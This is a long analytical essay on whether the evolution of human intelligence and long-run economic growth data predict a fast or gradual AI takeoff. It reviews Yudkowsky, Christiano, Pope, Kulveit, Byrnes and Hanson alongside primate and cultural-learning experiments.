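In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues from the fossil record that successive gains in intelligence did not become harder to find. If they had, a self-improving AI might stall, like the compiler in his debate with Hanson.

Yudkowsky starts from the fact that a human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which other organs could use instead. In a species near equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should therefore do about as much for survival and reproduction in the brain as in the immune system. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking helped little or extra neurons added little thinking, selection would favour using the saved energy elsewhere, and brains would shrink. Hominin brains instead grew about fourfold, and Yudkowsky infers that better designs made additional brain tissue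 more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox: when lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

He adds that progress did not slow down. By his dates, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. Because blind trial and error could keep finding improvements at this pace, he expects a mind that understands its own design to find them much faster.

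One reply is that selection for intelligence grew stronger, which could have hidden the growing difficulty. Yudkowsky agrees that it probably did grow stronger, but he thinks that population genetics limits how much this could hide. Suppose a new mutation raises the average number of surviving offspring by a fraction s in a population of N. Its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2s, and if it does spread, the expected time is

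generations = 2 ln(N) / s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% selective advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to about 26,000 generations. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen that far, evolution would have almost stopped.

The argument does count against the view that each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware. A human brain has about four times the volume of an ape's, but if that view were right, it might have needed a hundred times the volume.

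The growth of the brain is weaker evidence that returns to brain size did not diminish, because that inference assumes food stayed equally hard to get. Tattersall and colleagues report that most authorities think early stone tools were necessary for the brain's later growth, because they gave hominins a better diet. Dunbar finds that primates with larger brains for their weight tend to eat more fruit, which is a richer food than leaves. If energy became easier to get, brains could have grown even though each extra gram helped less than the one before.

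The formula also measures benefits in offspring, which may be a poor guide to gains in problem-solving. If people choose the cleverest available mate, someone slightly cleverer than their rivals can have many more offspring. An AI working on a scientific problem gets no such advantage. Yudkowsky accepts this exception but doubts that it explains much of the record. Dunbar's theory that primates evolved larger brains to manage life in larger groups would widen the exception, since much of a brain's value would then come from dealing with other brains.

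Yudkowsky also argues that shrinking returns would have let other species catch up, so it would be surprising to find one species as far ahead of the rest as *Homo sapiens* is today. But according to Tattersall and colleagues, brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, and Neanderthal brains were effectively the same size as those of *Homo sapiens* at the time. Until about 40,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* had close rivals, at least in brain size, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would expect if returns were shrinking.

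The recent loss of brain volume is the hardest fact for Yudkowsky to fit into his argument. By his own reasoning, a brain that shrinks as thinking becomes more efficient is a sign of sharply diminishing returns. Tattersall and colleagues explain the loss this way, saying that people got better results from less brain tissue once they could think in symbols. Yudkowsky allows in a footnote that returns may have levelled off over very recent history. But humans pulled furthest ahead in tools and population during that same period, so his argument has the least support in the period that matters most for using biological evolution as the reference class.

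Increases in brain size could also stop helping at some point beyond the human range. *Evolution of the human brain* argues that a brain's processing capacity peaks at about 3,500 ml, two to three times the modern human volume, and that a larger brain would work less efficiently. This limit applies to living tissue and need not apply to computer chips.

### From neurons to computing power

To turn the gap between chimpanzees and humans into a forecast, someone has to convert it into computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Let R be the ratio between the two brains, g the yearly growth factor, and k the power of network size to which computing needs are proportional. Then

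years to cross the gap = k × ln(R) / ln(g)

If a network three times larger needs three times the computing power, k is 1, and developers cross a threefold gap in eight to ten months. But developers usually train larger networks on more text. If the text grows in proportion to the network, k is 2, so tripling the size takes nine times the computing power and 16 to 19 months. Crossing the twofold gap in cortical neurons takes five to six months with k at 1 and 10 to 12 months with k at 2. If computing power only doubled each year, a threefold gap would take 19 months with k at 1 and a little over three years with k at 2.

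These answers are close to the one year that Alexander got by comparing the timelines of evolution and AI research. The agreement is mostly luck, because his figure depends on how long evolution took, while these depend on how many cells it produced.

The calculation treats neurons as a network's parameters, but synapses, the connections between neurons, are a closer match. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) cites limited evidence that synapse density is about the same across species, in which case the number of synapses would be roughly proportional to brain volume. Humans have 3.3 times the brain volume of chimpanzees, so counting synapses instead would change the answer very little.

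Yudkowsky disputes a much bigger assumption, that brain size made the difference. He thinks most of the difference came from better design. He argues that organ size can change quickly under strong selection, so if a larger australopithecine brain had been enough, humans would probably have taken much less time to evolve. He considers it pointless to use computing power alone to predict when AI will arrive, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can do.

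The calculation also assumes that the threefold increase crosses a threshold. GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which is more than four threefold increases in a single year. It was far more capable, but the gain from each threefold increase was nothing like the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A threefold increase would have such an effect only at a particular point on the scale, and brain sizes don't show where that point is for a neural network. If such a point exists, though, the calculation is a serious problem for gradualists, because developers would pass it within a year or two, leaving slightly weaker systems little time to change the economy first.

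### Sutskever's graph

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew a different lesson from brain sizes in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He argued that training networks on ever more text would end because there is only one internet. He then showed a graph of brain weight against body weight in mammals, with hominids on a steeper line than the rest. He took this as a precedent for AI, since biology had once found a different way to scale and researchers might find one too.

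Both axes of such a graph are logarithmic, so the slope of a line is the exponent a in

brain weight = constant × (body weight)ᵃ

For mammals in general, Schoenemann gives a slope of about 0.76 on a log-log plot of brain weight against body weight, so a mammal ten times heavier than another tends to have a brain about six times heavier. A steeper slope means that brain weight rises faster with body weight.

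The graph is weak evidence about AI because body weight has no clear counterpart in a neural network. A steeper line means that hominids had more brain for their bodies, but it doesn't mean that each gram of brain did more. The line also depends on which animals are compared. Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain is within 10% of the size expected from the monkeys and smaller primates in her sample. She suggests that the great apes are the outliers because their bodies are unusually large for their brains. Primates and rodents differ in how many neurons fit into a larger brain, which is a better example of a new way to scale. But monkeys share the primate pattern, so it can't explain what set humans apart.

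In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that AI was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, and he doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would by itself transform what AI can do. If he is right, the time needed to cross a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans depends on when researchers find a better method, and no one can predict that from the growth of computing power.

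## Experiments and explanations for why humans pulled ahead

Human brains had stopped growing well before farming began, and population and technology surged afterwards. Most explanations of this delay involve cumulative culture, which is knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to. Chimpanzees have a simpler kind of culture. Field researchers have identified 39 chimpanzee traditions that are habitual in some groups and absent in others, including ways of using tools, grooming and courting. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, point out that a single chimpanzee might have invented even the most complex of these tools, whereas no person could invent modern technology alone.

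The comparison between AI and human evolution depends on why only humans pulled ahead. Their rise is a reason to expect a jump in AI if they crossed a threshold that any learner would face, but not if they removed an obstacle that AI development never had.

### Christiano on changing selection pressures

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that humans pulled ahead suddenly because evolution had not previously been selecting for technology or culture. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends little on designing tools or building on other animals' ideas. A simple change might have made chimpanzees much better at both, but selection would not have favoured it. Once conditions changed and these skills began to increase reproductive success, selection could improve them quickly.

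Culture is especially hard for selection to favour, because selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even if their group gains a lot. Christiano generalises from this that when a process selects for some quantity, that quantity tends to change smoothly, but others can change abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise smoothly.

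Ngo named this the "changing selection pressures argument" in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). In the comments under Ngo's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defends the argument with an example. Someone who has studied physics for years and then needs abstract algebra for work on relativity may learn it very quickly. Graphs of their abilities would show a jump in algebra but not in physics.

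Ngo was not convinced. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. One commenter reasoned that Christiano needs both to be true, which leaves his argument a 15% chance of being right:

0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

Ngo had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, because he thought the debate was so narrow that it left out most of what matters. Shah objected that the first claim supports the other side, because if a simple change could transform a chimpanzee, one might also transform a neural network. Multiplying the probabilities of two claims is not very meaningful when careful readers disagree about which side one of them supports.

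Ngo then put the question more cleanly. Suppose someone bred monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Would their rise be much smoother than that of humans? Shah thought it would, and Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would not.

Their answers depend on why other animals lack language, teaching and precise imitation. Ngo gave a 40% probability that these skills are not much use to an animal without nearly human general and social abilities, 45% that they would be useful but selection does not favour them directly, and 15% that they are too complex for such an animal to acquire. Only the second explanation supports Christiano. Under the other two, some abilities become valuable or attainable only once others are in place, so an AI could improve abruptly even if its developers had aimed at usefulness all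 along.

Some evidence also counts against the 45% explanation. Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, the speaker may lie, and the listener may never return the favour. But chimpanzees and other animals have evolved various kinds of altruism despite similar obstacles, perhaps starting among relatives. If crude culture would have helped them even more, it is odd that it never took hold. Ngo still ranked this explanation first because he found it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

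He also doubts the foresight of AI developers, and suspects that researchers would not have predicted the huge benefits of cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it. AI researchers have overlooked important ideas before, as when most of them dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of such networks. An idea that becomes more valuable with more computing power may also have a larger effect if researchers find it ten years late, because they will try it on far bigger machines.

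Developers may also select for the wrong thing. They often train systems on whatever they can measure and hope that wider ability follows, as it did with GPT-3. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same objection and adds another. Natural selection moves in small steps, so if it produced a rapid rise in intelligence, some small changes in design must bring large gains. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Christiano in 2021. A commenter on *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* answered that evolution may have begun selecting for intelligence late. Progress after that could have been smooth, and fast only by evolution's standards.

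Shah's defence is that even developers who searched as blindly as evolution would see usefulness rise smoothly, as long as they kept the more useful systems. This is convincing for overall usefulness, partly because people can make up for what an AI lacks. A program that does half of a job is useful if someone can do the rest, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself. The defence is much less convincing for an ability that nobody measures.

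Christiano's argument could explain why brains grew, but it does not explain the long delay between modern brains and farming.

### How accurate copying keeps a skill alive

Ngo supported his 40% explanation with Lewis and Laland's work on how accurately one individual copies another. His example can be worked out by hand. Suppose each individual who has a skill teaches one other, who learns it correctly with probability p. The expected number who ever have the skill, counting its inventor, is

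1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

If copying a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the expected chain is 10 individuals long. Raising the success rate to 95% doubles the length to 20, because it halves the failure rate. At 99%, the chain reaches 100. A skill that lasts longer gives more individuals a chance to improve it or combine it with something else.

This calculation has no threshold, since the chain gets steadily longer as errors become rarer. A threshold appears if each individual teaches several others. With two pupils each, a skill tends to spread when more than half of the attempts to teach it succeed and to die out when fewer do. The uranium pile described earlier works the same way, with neutrons in place of pupils.

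Lewis and Laland used a computer simulation of a whole group to test whether more accurate copying could produce cumulative culture. The group can invent ten skills from nothing, and it starts with two of them. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents another of the ten, combines two skills it already has, modifies one, or loses one. Less useful skills are more likely to disappear. The simulation represents more accurate copying as a lower rate of loss.

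Small changes in the loss rate determined whether culture built up. The rates of combination and modification mattered less, and the rate of new invention hardly mattered. On this model, a species can advance without becoming more inventive if its members forget less of what others invented.

The change is sharp partly because of how the model works. In the main version, every step either adds a skill or removes one, so the collection tends to grow if fewer than half of the steps are losses and to shrink if more than half are. If every addition succeeded, a loss rate of 40% would leave about 1,000 skills after 5,000 steps, while a rate of 60% would leave hardly any. Lewis and Laland got broadly similar results when they let the rates vary independently. The simulation shows that accurate copying could have set off cumulative culture, but it can't show that this happened in human ancestors.

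One of Ngo's commenters also objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house. As copying improves, each skill may become teachable quite suddenly, but different skills will do so at different times, so the total number of teachable skills could rise smoothly. Ngo agreed that this was a good point, though he thought copying accuracy would matter more when some skills build on others.

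*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) describes a simulation in which brains and social learning evolve together. If most individuals already learn from others, large brains and social learning evolve under a wide range of conditions once copying is more than 85% accurate. If most start out learning alone, which the paper describes as more realistic, the threshold rises to nearly 100%. A fitness valley separates the two starting points, where relying a little more on others leaves an individual worse off. The simulation's assumptions were deliberately unfavourable to social learning, and the paper notes that they may exaggerate the effect.

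A valley like this would help explain why cumulative culture is so rare. It also fits Ngo's 40% explanation better than it fits Christiano's argument, because culture in such a valley is nearly useless until the animals are already good at it. But the valley gets shallower as social learning becomes more common, so how well it explains why other apes didn't develop cumulative culture depends on how much they already learn from one another.

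### Pope on learning that dies with the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human rise has a simple cause with no counterpart in AI. "Sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's term for a sudden, broad gain in an AI's abilities that its safety training fails to keep up with.

Like Yudkowsky in 2008, Pope starts from the idea that most animals' learning dies with them, while humans pass some of theirs on. He estimates how much difference this makes by supposing that a brain adjusts itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

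2 updates a second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates

If only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the shared culture, that leaves

1.2 billion / 10,000 = 120,000 updates

Evolution makes one update per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster. Pope considers this estimate conservative because a single update to a brain probably stores more information than one generation of selection. He concludes that human brains improved smoothly, with little visible effect until people could pass on enough of what they learned. Progress then sped up enormously, even though individual brains had not suddenly become much better.

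The one-in-10,000 figure is a guess, but the conclusion holds even if the true figure is much lower. If only one part in ten million were passed on, culture would still add 120 updates for every one that evolution adds. But chimpanzees also pass on at least something, which is a problem for Pope's argument. By the same arithmetic, their technology should long ago have started to advance much faster than their genes. That hasn't happened, probably because each generation learns much the same skills as the one before, and progress requires someone to add to them.

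### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Pope's account depends on humans being far better than other apes at learning from one another. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had not been to school. All the apes and children took the same 16 tests, which lasted three to five hours in total.

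The researchers wanted to distinguish between two explanations for what sets humans apart. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should beat the apes by a similar margin on every test. If humans have a special talent for taking part in a culture, the children should be ahead on social tests but not on physical ones.

| Test | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
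| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by its sound | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communicating | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and reading intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The overall results match the second idea closely, but the social gap depends heavily on the copying test, which had only three trials. The social score averages the scores for copying, for communicating, and for following gaze and reading intentions. Copying accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the children still lead, but by about 20 percentage points instead of 38.

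Herrmann and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that humans are set apart by a general ability to grasp hidden causes, such as other people's thoughts. Their evidence is that the children also did better on three tests of cause and effect, including finding a reward by its sound. Such an ability would improve many kinds of thinking at once, so it would fit the evolution class better than a talent for copying does.

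The age difference also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children matched them on physical tests at a quarter of their age. That might mean the two species start with similar abilities, or that human children are better learners in general. The tests also used human demonstrators, although the researchers cite earlier work in which apes did no better with demonstrators of their own species.

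### What animals can copy

Some primatologists doubt that apes copy techniques at all. They think that seeing other apes at work draws an ape's attention to the right place or object, and that the ape then works out the technique for itself. If so, an ape could have invented alone any skill it seems to have copied.

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) tested this with a puzzle box at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it shut. Sixty-six chimpanzees in two groups had the box and plenty of balls for three months, and none solved it. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the next 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching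 it work at least nine times.

The chimpanzees learned something from one another that none had discovered alone, but they were not good at learning this way. One watched 406 successful attempts and never succeeded herself. The evidence from the first three months is also incomplete, because the researchers lost much of their video in a theft and relied partly on their own observations to show that the animals had tried.

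In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) found that bumblebees could learn from trained bees how to open a two-step puzzle box. Copying a skill that is too hard to invent therefore does not require a large brain. In both experiments, however, people supplied the invention, so neither shows whether the animals would improve it.

Homing pigeons improve on the routes they inherit, which become more efficient over several "generations" as newcomers join experienced birds. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) reproduces this with simulated birds that have no sophisticated communication or thought. Improvement across generations can therefore be very simple when there is a fixed goal, such as a short way home, but this is far less than a culture that keeps finding new goals and new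 kinds of tool.

These experiments suggest that the difference between humans and other animals is one of degree, though a very large one. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* (2025) similarly describes the main differences as humans imitating more exactly, experimenting more often and spreading new behaviour faster. Lewis and Laland's simulation suggests that such differences could be enough to determine whether a culture accumulates.

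### Kulveit on the missing trigger

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Pope has the biology wrong. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, he lists many ways animals pass on information without changing their genes. Parents teach their young or let them watch, mothers' hormones affect their offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams for the next generation. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (2025) likewise notes that researchers have documented social learning across vertebrates.

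Kulveit argues that if passing on more learning had been so valuable, evolution would probably have expanded these channels long ago. He thinks monkeys have plenty of capacity for imitation, because about 10% of the neurons in two parts of their cortex are mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. But capacity for watching hand movements doesn't necessarily make an animal good at copying solutions, and the chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested succeeded in only 10% of trials.

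A commenter replied that without language, none of Kulveit's channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit agreed that language matters but drew the opposite conclusion. In Kulveit's view, a language is more like computer code than a large store of data, so it could have arrived quite suddenly and then made many other things possible.

He illustrates this with a fantasy in which an ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that gives a 50% advantage in survival and reproduction. The string takes up only as much space as 16 letters of plain text, so any ape could pass it on. But it would be hard to find, because a random guess would be right about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. Human history would then be a very long wait followed by a leap, even though parents had always been able to teach their children.

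Kulveit suggests that culture itself may have been the trigger for humans pulling ahead. Once the average idea spread to more than one new person, ideas could change and compete in a second evolutionary search, much faster than the genetic one. That search could have found fire, language and trade, each of which made people better at finding more ideas. Kulveit claims only that nobody knows enough to rule out something like this.

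Kulveit also warns against inferring why humans pulled ahead from what they are like today. Humans have been evolving for perhaps ten thousand generations in a world that culture has changed. Chihuahuas are now very different from wolves, and their loyalty doesn't explain why their ancestors became dogs. Similarly, the children in the tests may be good at copying because their ancestors already had a culture worth copying, in which case this skill would be a result of the human rise as well as a cause.

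A lucky trigger explains some parts of history better than others. Another commenter pointed out that farming began independently in six places. Six groups are very unlikely to have made the same improbable discovery within a few thousand years, so farming probably depended on conditions that many societies had reached. Language or something else much older could still have been a single lucky discovery.

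### Byrnes's three ingredients

Pope explains how people pass on ideas, but not how they choose the good ones and keep building on them. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI might work like a brain, argues in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) that progress needs three things together:

1. Generation: someone has to produce new ideas and pass them on.
2. Selection: people have to keep the ideas that are true or useful and drop the others.
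3. Open-ended accumulation: new ideas have to build on the ones that survived, with no fixed limit.

Evolution meets the same requirements through mutation, survival and inheritance. If an AI only generates and spreads ideas, Byrnes expects it to fill the world with nonsense unless people sort through what it produces. If AIs can also do the sorting, he thinks a group of them could go as far beyond today's human knowledge as today's is beyond ancient Egypt's.

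Selection can work through experiment or through judgement. Evolution uses only something like experiment, trying each design and keeping what survives. Mathematicians can rely on judgement alone. After a month in a locked building with pens and paper, they would know more mathematics despite receiving no new information from outside. Byrnes believes that most intellectual progress uses both, with people using judgement to decide which experiments are worth doing.

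Experiments on people suggest that judgement matters less for simple technology. Researchers have had chains of volunteers make paper aeroplanes, baskets and hand axes, with each person learning from the one before. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), a review of such work, the products can improve even when nobody understands why a change helps, as long as people copy the versions that work best. Teaching, language and larger groups make improvement more likely, as the simulations predicted.

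Trial and error is a practical way to design a basket, which takes an afternoon to make and quickly shows its faults, but a much worse way to design a nuclear reactor. Judgement may therefore have added little in the Stone Age and a great deal once people began to work on things that were expensive to get wrong. Byrnes partly accepts the complaint that fields with few decisive tests, such as philosophy and economics, progress slowly.

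Byrnes's account explains why chimpanzee traditions don't grow into a technology, which Pope's arithmetic can't, but it is harder to test. Byrnes doesn't show which of the three ingredients chimpanzees lack or when human ancestors acquired it, and no experiment has measured all three in the same animals. Almost any stalled culture could be explained by saying that some necessary ingredient was missing.

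### What each explanation implies for AI

Pope's account gives the least reason to expect a jump. If humans rose because they stopped losing nearly everything they learned, AI can repeat this only if its developers are wasting something on a similar scale, and Pope thinks they are not. Kulveit disagrees, pointing out that anything new someone explained to GPT-4 was lost by the next conversation. Pope allows that takeoff could be fast for other reasons, such as AIs doing AI research or collecting their own training data, but he expects either to be less abrupt than the human rise.

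Byrnes expects a major transition, though probably over a couple of years rather than in a single training run. He wrote that the AI models then publicly available lacked the full set of ingredients because they could not permanently correct what they knew, the way people and scientific communities do. He also noted that no AI had yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, but AI systems have since proved several.

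| Explanation | What would make a jump in AI more likely | What would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Selection had ignored culture | Developers overlook an important ability or can't measure it | They keep rewarding overall usefulness |
| Copying became accurate enough | AIs build on each other's work, and errors become rare enough for long chains to hold | People check the work at every stage, or different skills become reliable at different times |
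| Learning stopped dying with the learner | AI development still wastes most of what its systems learn | Developers already keep most of it |
| Culture needed a lucky trigger | One short, hard-to-find idea is missing | Progress depends on many small ideas |
| Three ingredients came together | A single new system supplies the last one | The last one improves over several generations of systems |

Several of these explanations could be true together. More accurate copying could have preserved skills long enough for people to start combining them, and a culture worth learning from would then have changed what natural selection favoured. In that case, Christiano would be right that selection pressures changed, but the human rise would have partly caused that change.

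All the explanations except Christiano's attribute the sudden change mainly to how a group accumulates knowledge rather than to how clever its members are. This weakens the simplest form of the evolution class, in which a brain three times larger crosses a threshold and advanced technology follows. An AI that learns from human writing begins with much of the knowledge that people took thousands of generations to collect. Learning to use that knowledge could be gradual, as Pope expects, while adding to it could speed up sharply once AIs can judge their own ideas and build on them without help. Humans took a very long time to get from their first traditions to farming, but their ideas had to pass through small groups of people who forgot things, died young and rarely met strangers. AI systems can exchange copies of their work in seconds, so there is little reason to expect the same delay.

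## Long-run economic growth data

People took a very long time to start farming, but then the population doubled more than two hundred times faster than before. Hanson based a forecast on changes like this. He divides economic history into growth modes, eras in which the world economy doubles at a roughly fixed interval, and asks what the next mode would look like if it resembled the last few.

### How Hanson fits the modes

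In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson uses 54 estimates of world output between two million BC and 2000. Most come from the economic historian Bradford DeLong, who used population estimates to extend modern output figures back in time. DeLong inferred early incomes from population growth, reasoning that a population near subsistence grows faster when people have more to live on. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC.

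He then looks for a few exponential curves whose sum matches the estimates:

Y(t) = a₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + …

Here Y is world output in year t, each d is the doubling time of one mode, and each a sets that mode's size at the start. Hanson chooses the values that minimize the squared differences between the logarithms of Y and of the estimates. Using logarithms makes a 10% error in 5000 BC count as much as a 10% error in 1990. Without them, the last few decades would dominate the fit because output was so much larger.

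His best fit uses four curves. The row for brains comes from fossils and is not part of the fit.

| Mode | Doubling time | Dominant from | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 270-fold |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | about 15-fold |
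| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4-fold |

An economy's growth can speed up abruptly even when each part of the economy grows at a steady rate. Suppose industry makes up 1% of an economy and doubles every 15 years, while the rest doubles every 900 years. The whole economy then doubles about every 570 years. A century later, industry makes up half the economy, which now doubles about every 30 years. A new growth mode can therefore exist for a long time before it has much effect on total growth. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

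Hanson finds the 58-year mode hard to interpret. It seems to be there only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a simple sum allows. In the version he prefers, he combines an old mode x and a new mode y like this:

C = (xᵖ + yᵖ)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary sum. The switch between modes is sharper when p is higher, as when farmers and hunters compete for the same land, and more gradual when p is near zero, as when industry and farming complement each other. The 58-year mode disappears, and the doubling times become 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry.

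Industry grows so fast in this version because it is still taking over, and it catches up with the older part of the economy only in 2020. The formula then makes total growth the average of the two modes' rates, which is almost 6% a year, while world output actually grows about 2.8% a year. Part of the gap comes from DeLong's data, which include an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, only a quarter of the gap, so Hanson's preferred version still overestimates recent growth by a lot.

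### A doubling every few weeks

Hanson's best-known forecast uses the 15-year doubling time from the simple sum. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for IEEE Spectrum, he rounds the earlier speed-ups to 250-fold for farming and 60-fold for industry. If the next one is of similar size, the new doubling time will be between

783 weeks / 250 ≈ 3 weeks

and

783 weeks / 60 ≈ 13 weeks

The article gives a doubling time of a week to a month, but applying its own factors to today's 25-year doubling time gives a slower 5 to 22 weeks. Extrapolating from growth data therefore also gives a very fast new era, even though these data belong to the technology class, which people usually associate with gradual change.

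The exact doubling time depends heavily on how Hanson divides up the past. His preferred version gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message announcing an early version of the work, he gave a range of one month to four years. In the simple sum, the four-year figure comes from counting the Industrial Revolution as two speed-ups, one 15-fold and one fourfold. Another fourfold speed-up would then cut the doubling time only from 15 years to about four. To get a doubling time of weeks, the Industrial Revolution has to be counted as a single speed-up.

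The date of the next growth mode is even less certain. By Hanson's count, the economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so a new mode might already be overdue. If the industrial era instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did before humans appeared, the next mode should arrive by about 2075. Hanson also tested his method by fitting only the data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the takeover by industry around 2060 instead of 2020.

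Hanson expects that if the switch were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable change, and might grow a million-fold over the next two years. This could count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test, because growth would still be normal in at least one of the four years before output first doubled within a single year.

Hanson also has an economic reason to connect the next growth mode with AI. Farming, energy, transport and construction each account for only a small part of a rich economy, so improving any one of them could not speed up the whole economy much. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace most human labour would affect nearly everything. Factories could build these machines much faster than people can raise and educate children, and the machines'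 cost would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. He expects this to produce very rapid growth even if the machines are no cleverer than people.

### The case that both classes share

Hanson denies that one small project could achieve extremely fast growth alone, though he does not dispute that such growth is possible. In *Foom Debate, Again*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he bases this on the three times when growth sped up greatly, suddenly and for good: the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors came and went over the same few million years without this effect, so he thinks one more, such as an AI's ability to redesign itself, is unlikely to have it. The gains also spread more equally each time, and each speed-up seems to have come mainly from better ways to share innovations, which help many groups at once. He calls all this a useful but weak starting point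 for a forecast.

The arrival of humans is also the evolution class's only case, so it is the most important example in both classes, but Yudkowsky and Hanson interpret it differently. Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees and sees a better brain that let humans surpass every other species. Hanson looks at output and sees growth speed up, though the economy still took 230,000 years to double. The size of this speed-up is especially doubtful, because Hanson has to compare the growth of human output with the growth of animal brains, and he admits that the two are not directly comparable.

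Most of the explanations in the previous section attribute the human rise to how groups accumulate knowledge, which supports Hanson's view of its cause. But the human rise is also Yudkowsky's best evidence about who gets the gains, because the other apes got almost none. Hanson's trend towards wider sharing consists of three events. The human rise is the first of them, and the only one in which a new kind of mind produced the growth, as AI would.

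### Too few cases and poor records

Three transitions are a very small sample, and only farming and industry allow a comparison of output before and after. Even if the next speed-up came from the same distribution as those two, its size would have only a one-in-three chance of falling between theirs, because each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. Hanson replies that it would be foolish to ignore the few cases there are, and that similar forecasts would have sounded just as fantastic before the earlier transitions. His reply is a good reason to take much faster growth seriously, but it doesn't justify a range as narrow as 3 to 13 weeks.

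The oldest data are also very unreliable. Roodman, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found problems with both of the estimates that Hanson had added for prehistory. The figure of 10,000 people comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, who may have been only a small part of the population. The figure of half a million appears to be a mistake in arithmetic. Its author multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives

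34.5 million × 0.28 ≈ 9.7 million

That is more people than the four million or so alive when farming began. If that estimate were right, the population would not have grown steadily during Hanson's hunting mode. Hanson rejected older estimates as decades-old speculation, but they run from 125,000 people in one million BC to about 3.3 million in 25,000 BC, which implies a doubling about every 200,000 years, close to Hanson's own figure.

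Records for the farming era are only slightly better. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced a widely used set of population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an old book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas many of these researchers rely on, defended their early estimates by saying "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman, who quotes them in a post for Open Philanthropy, adds that most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so population gives a rough estimate of economic output.

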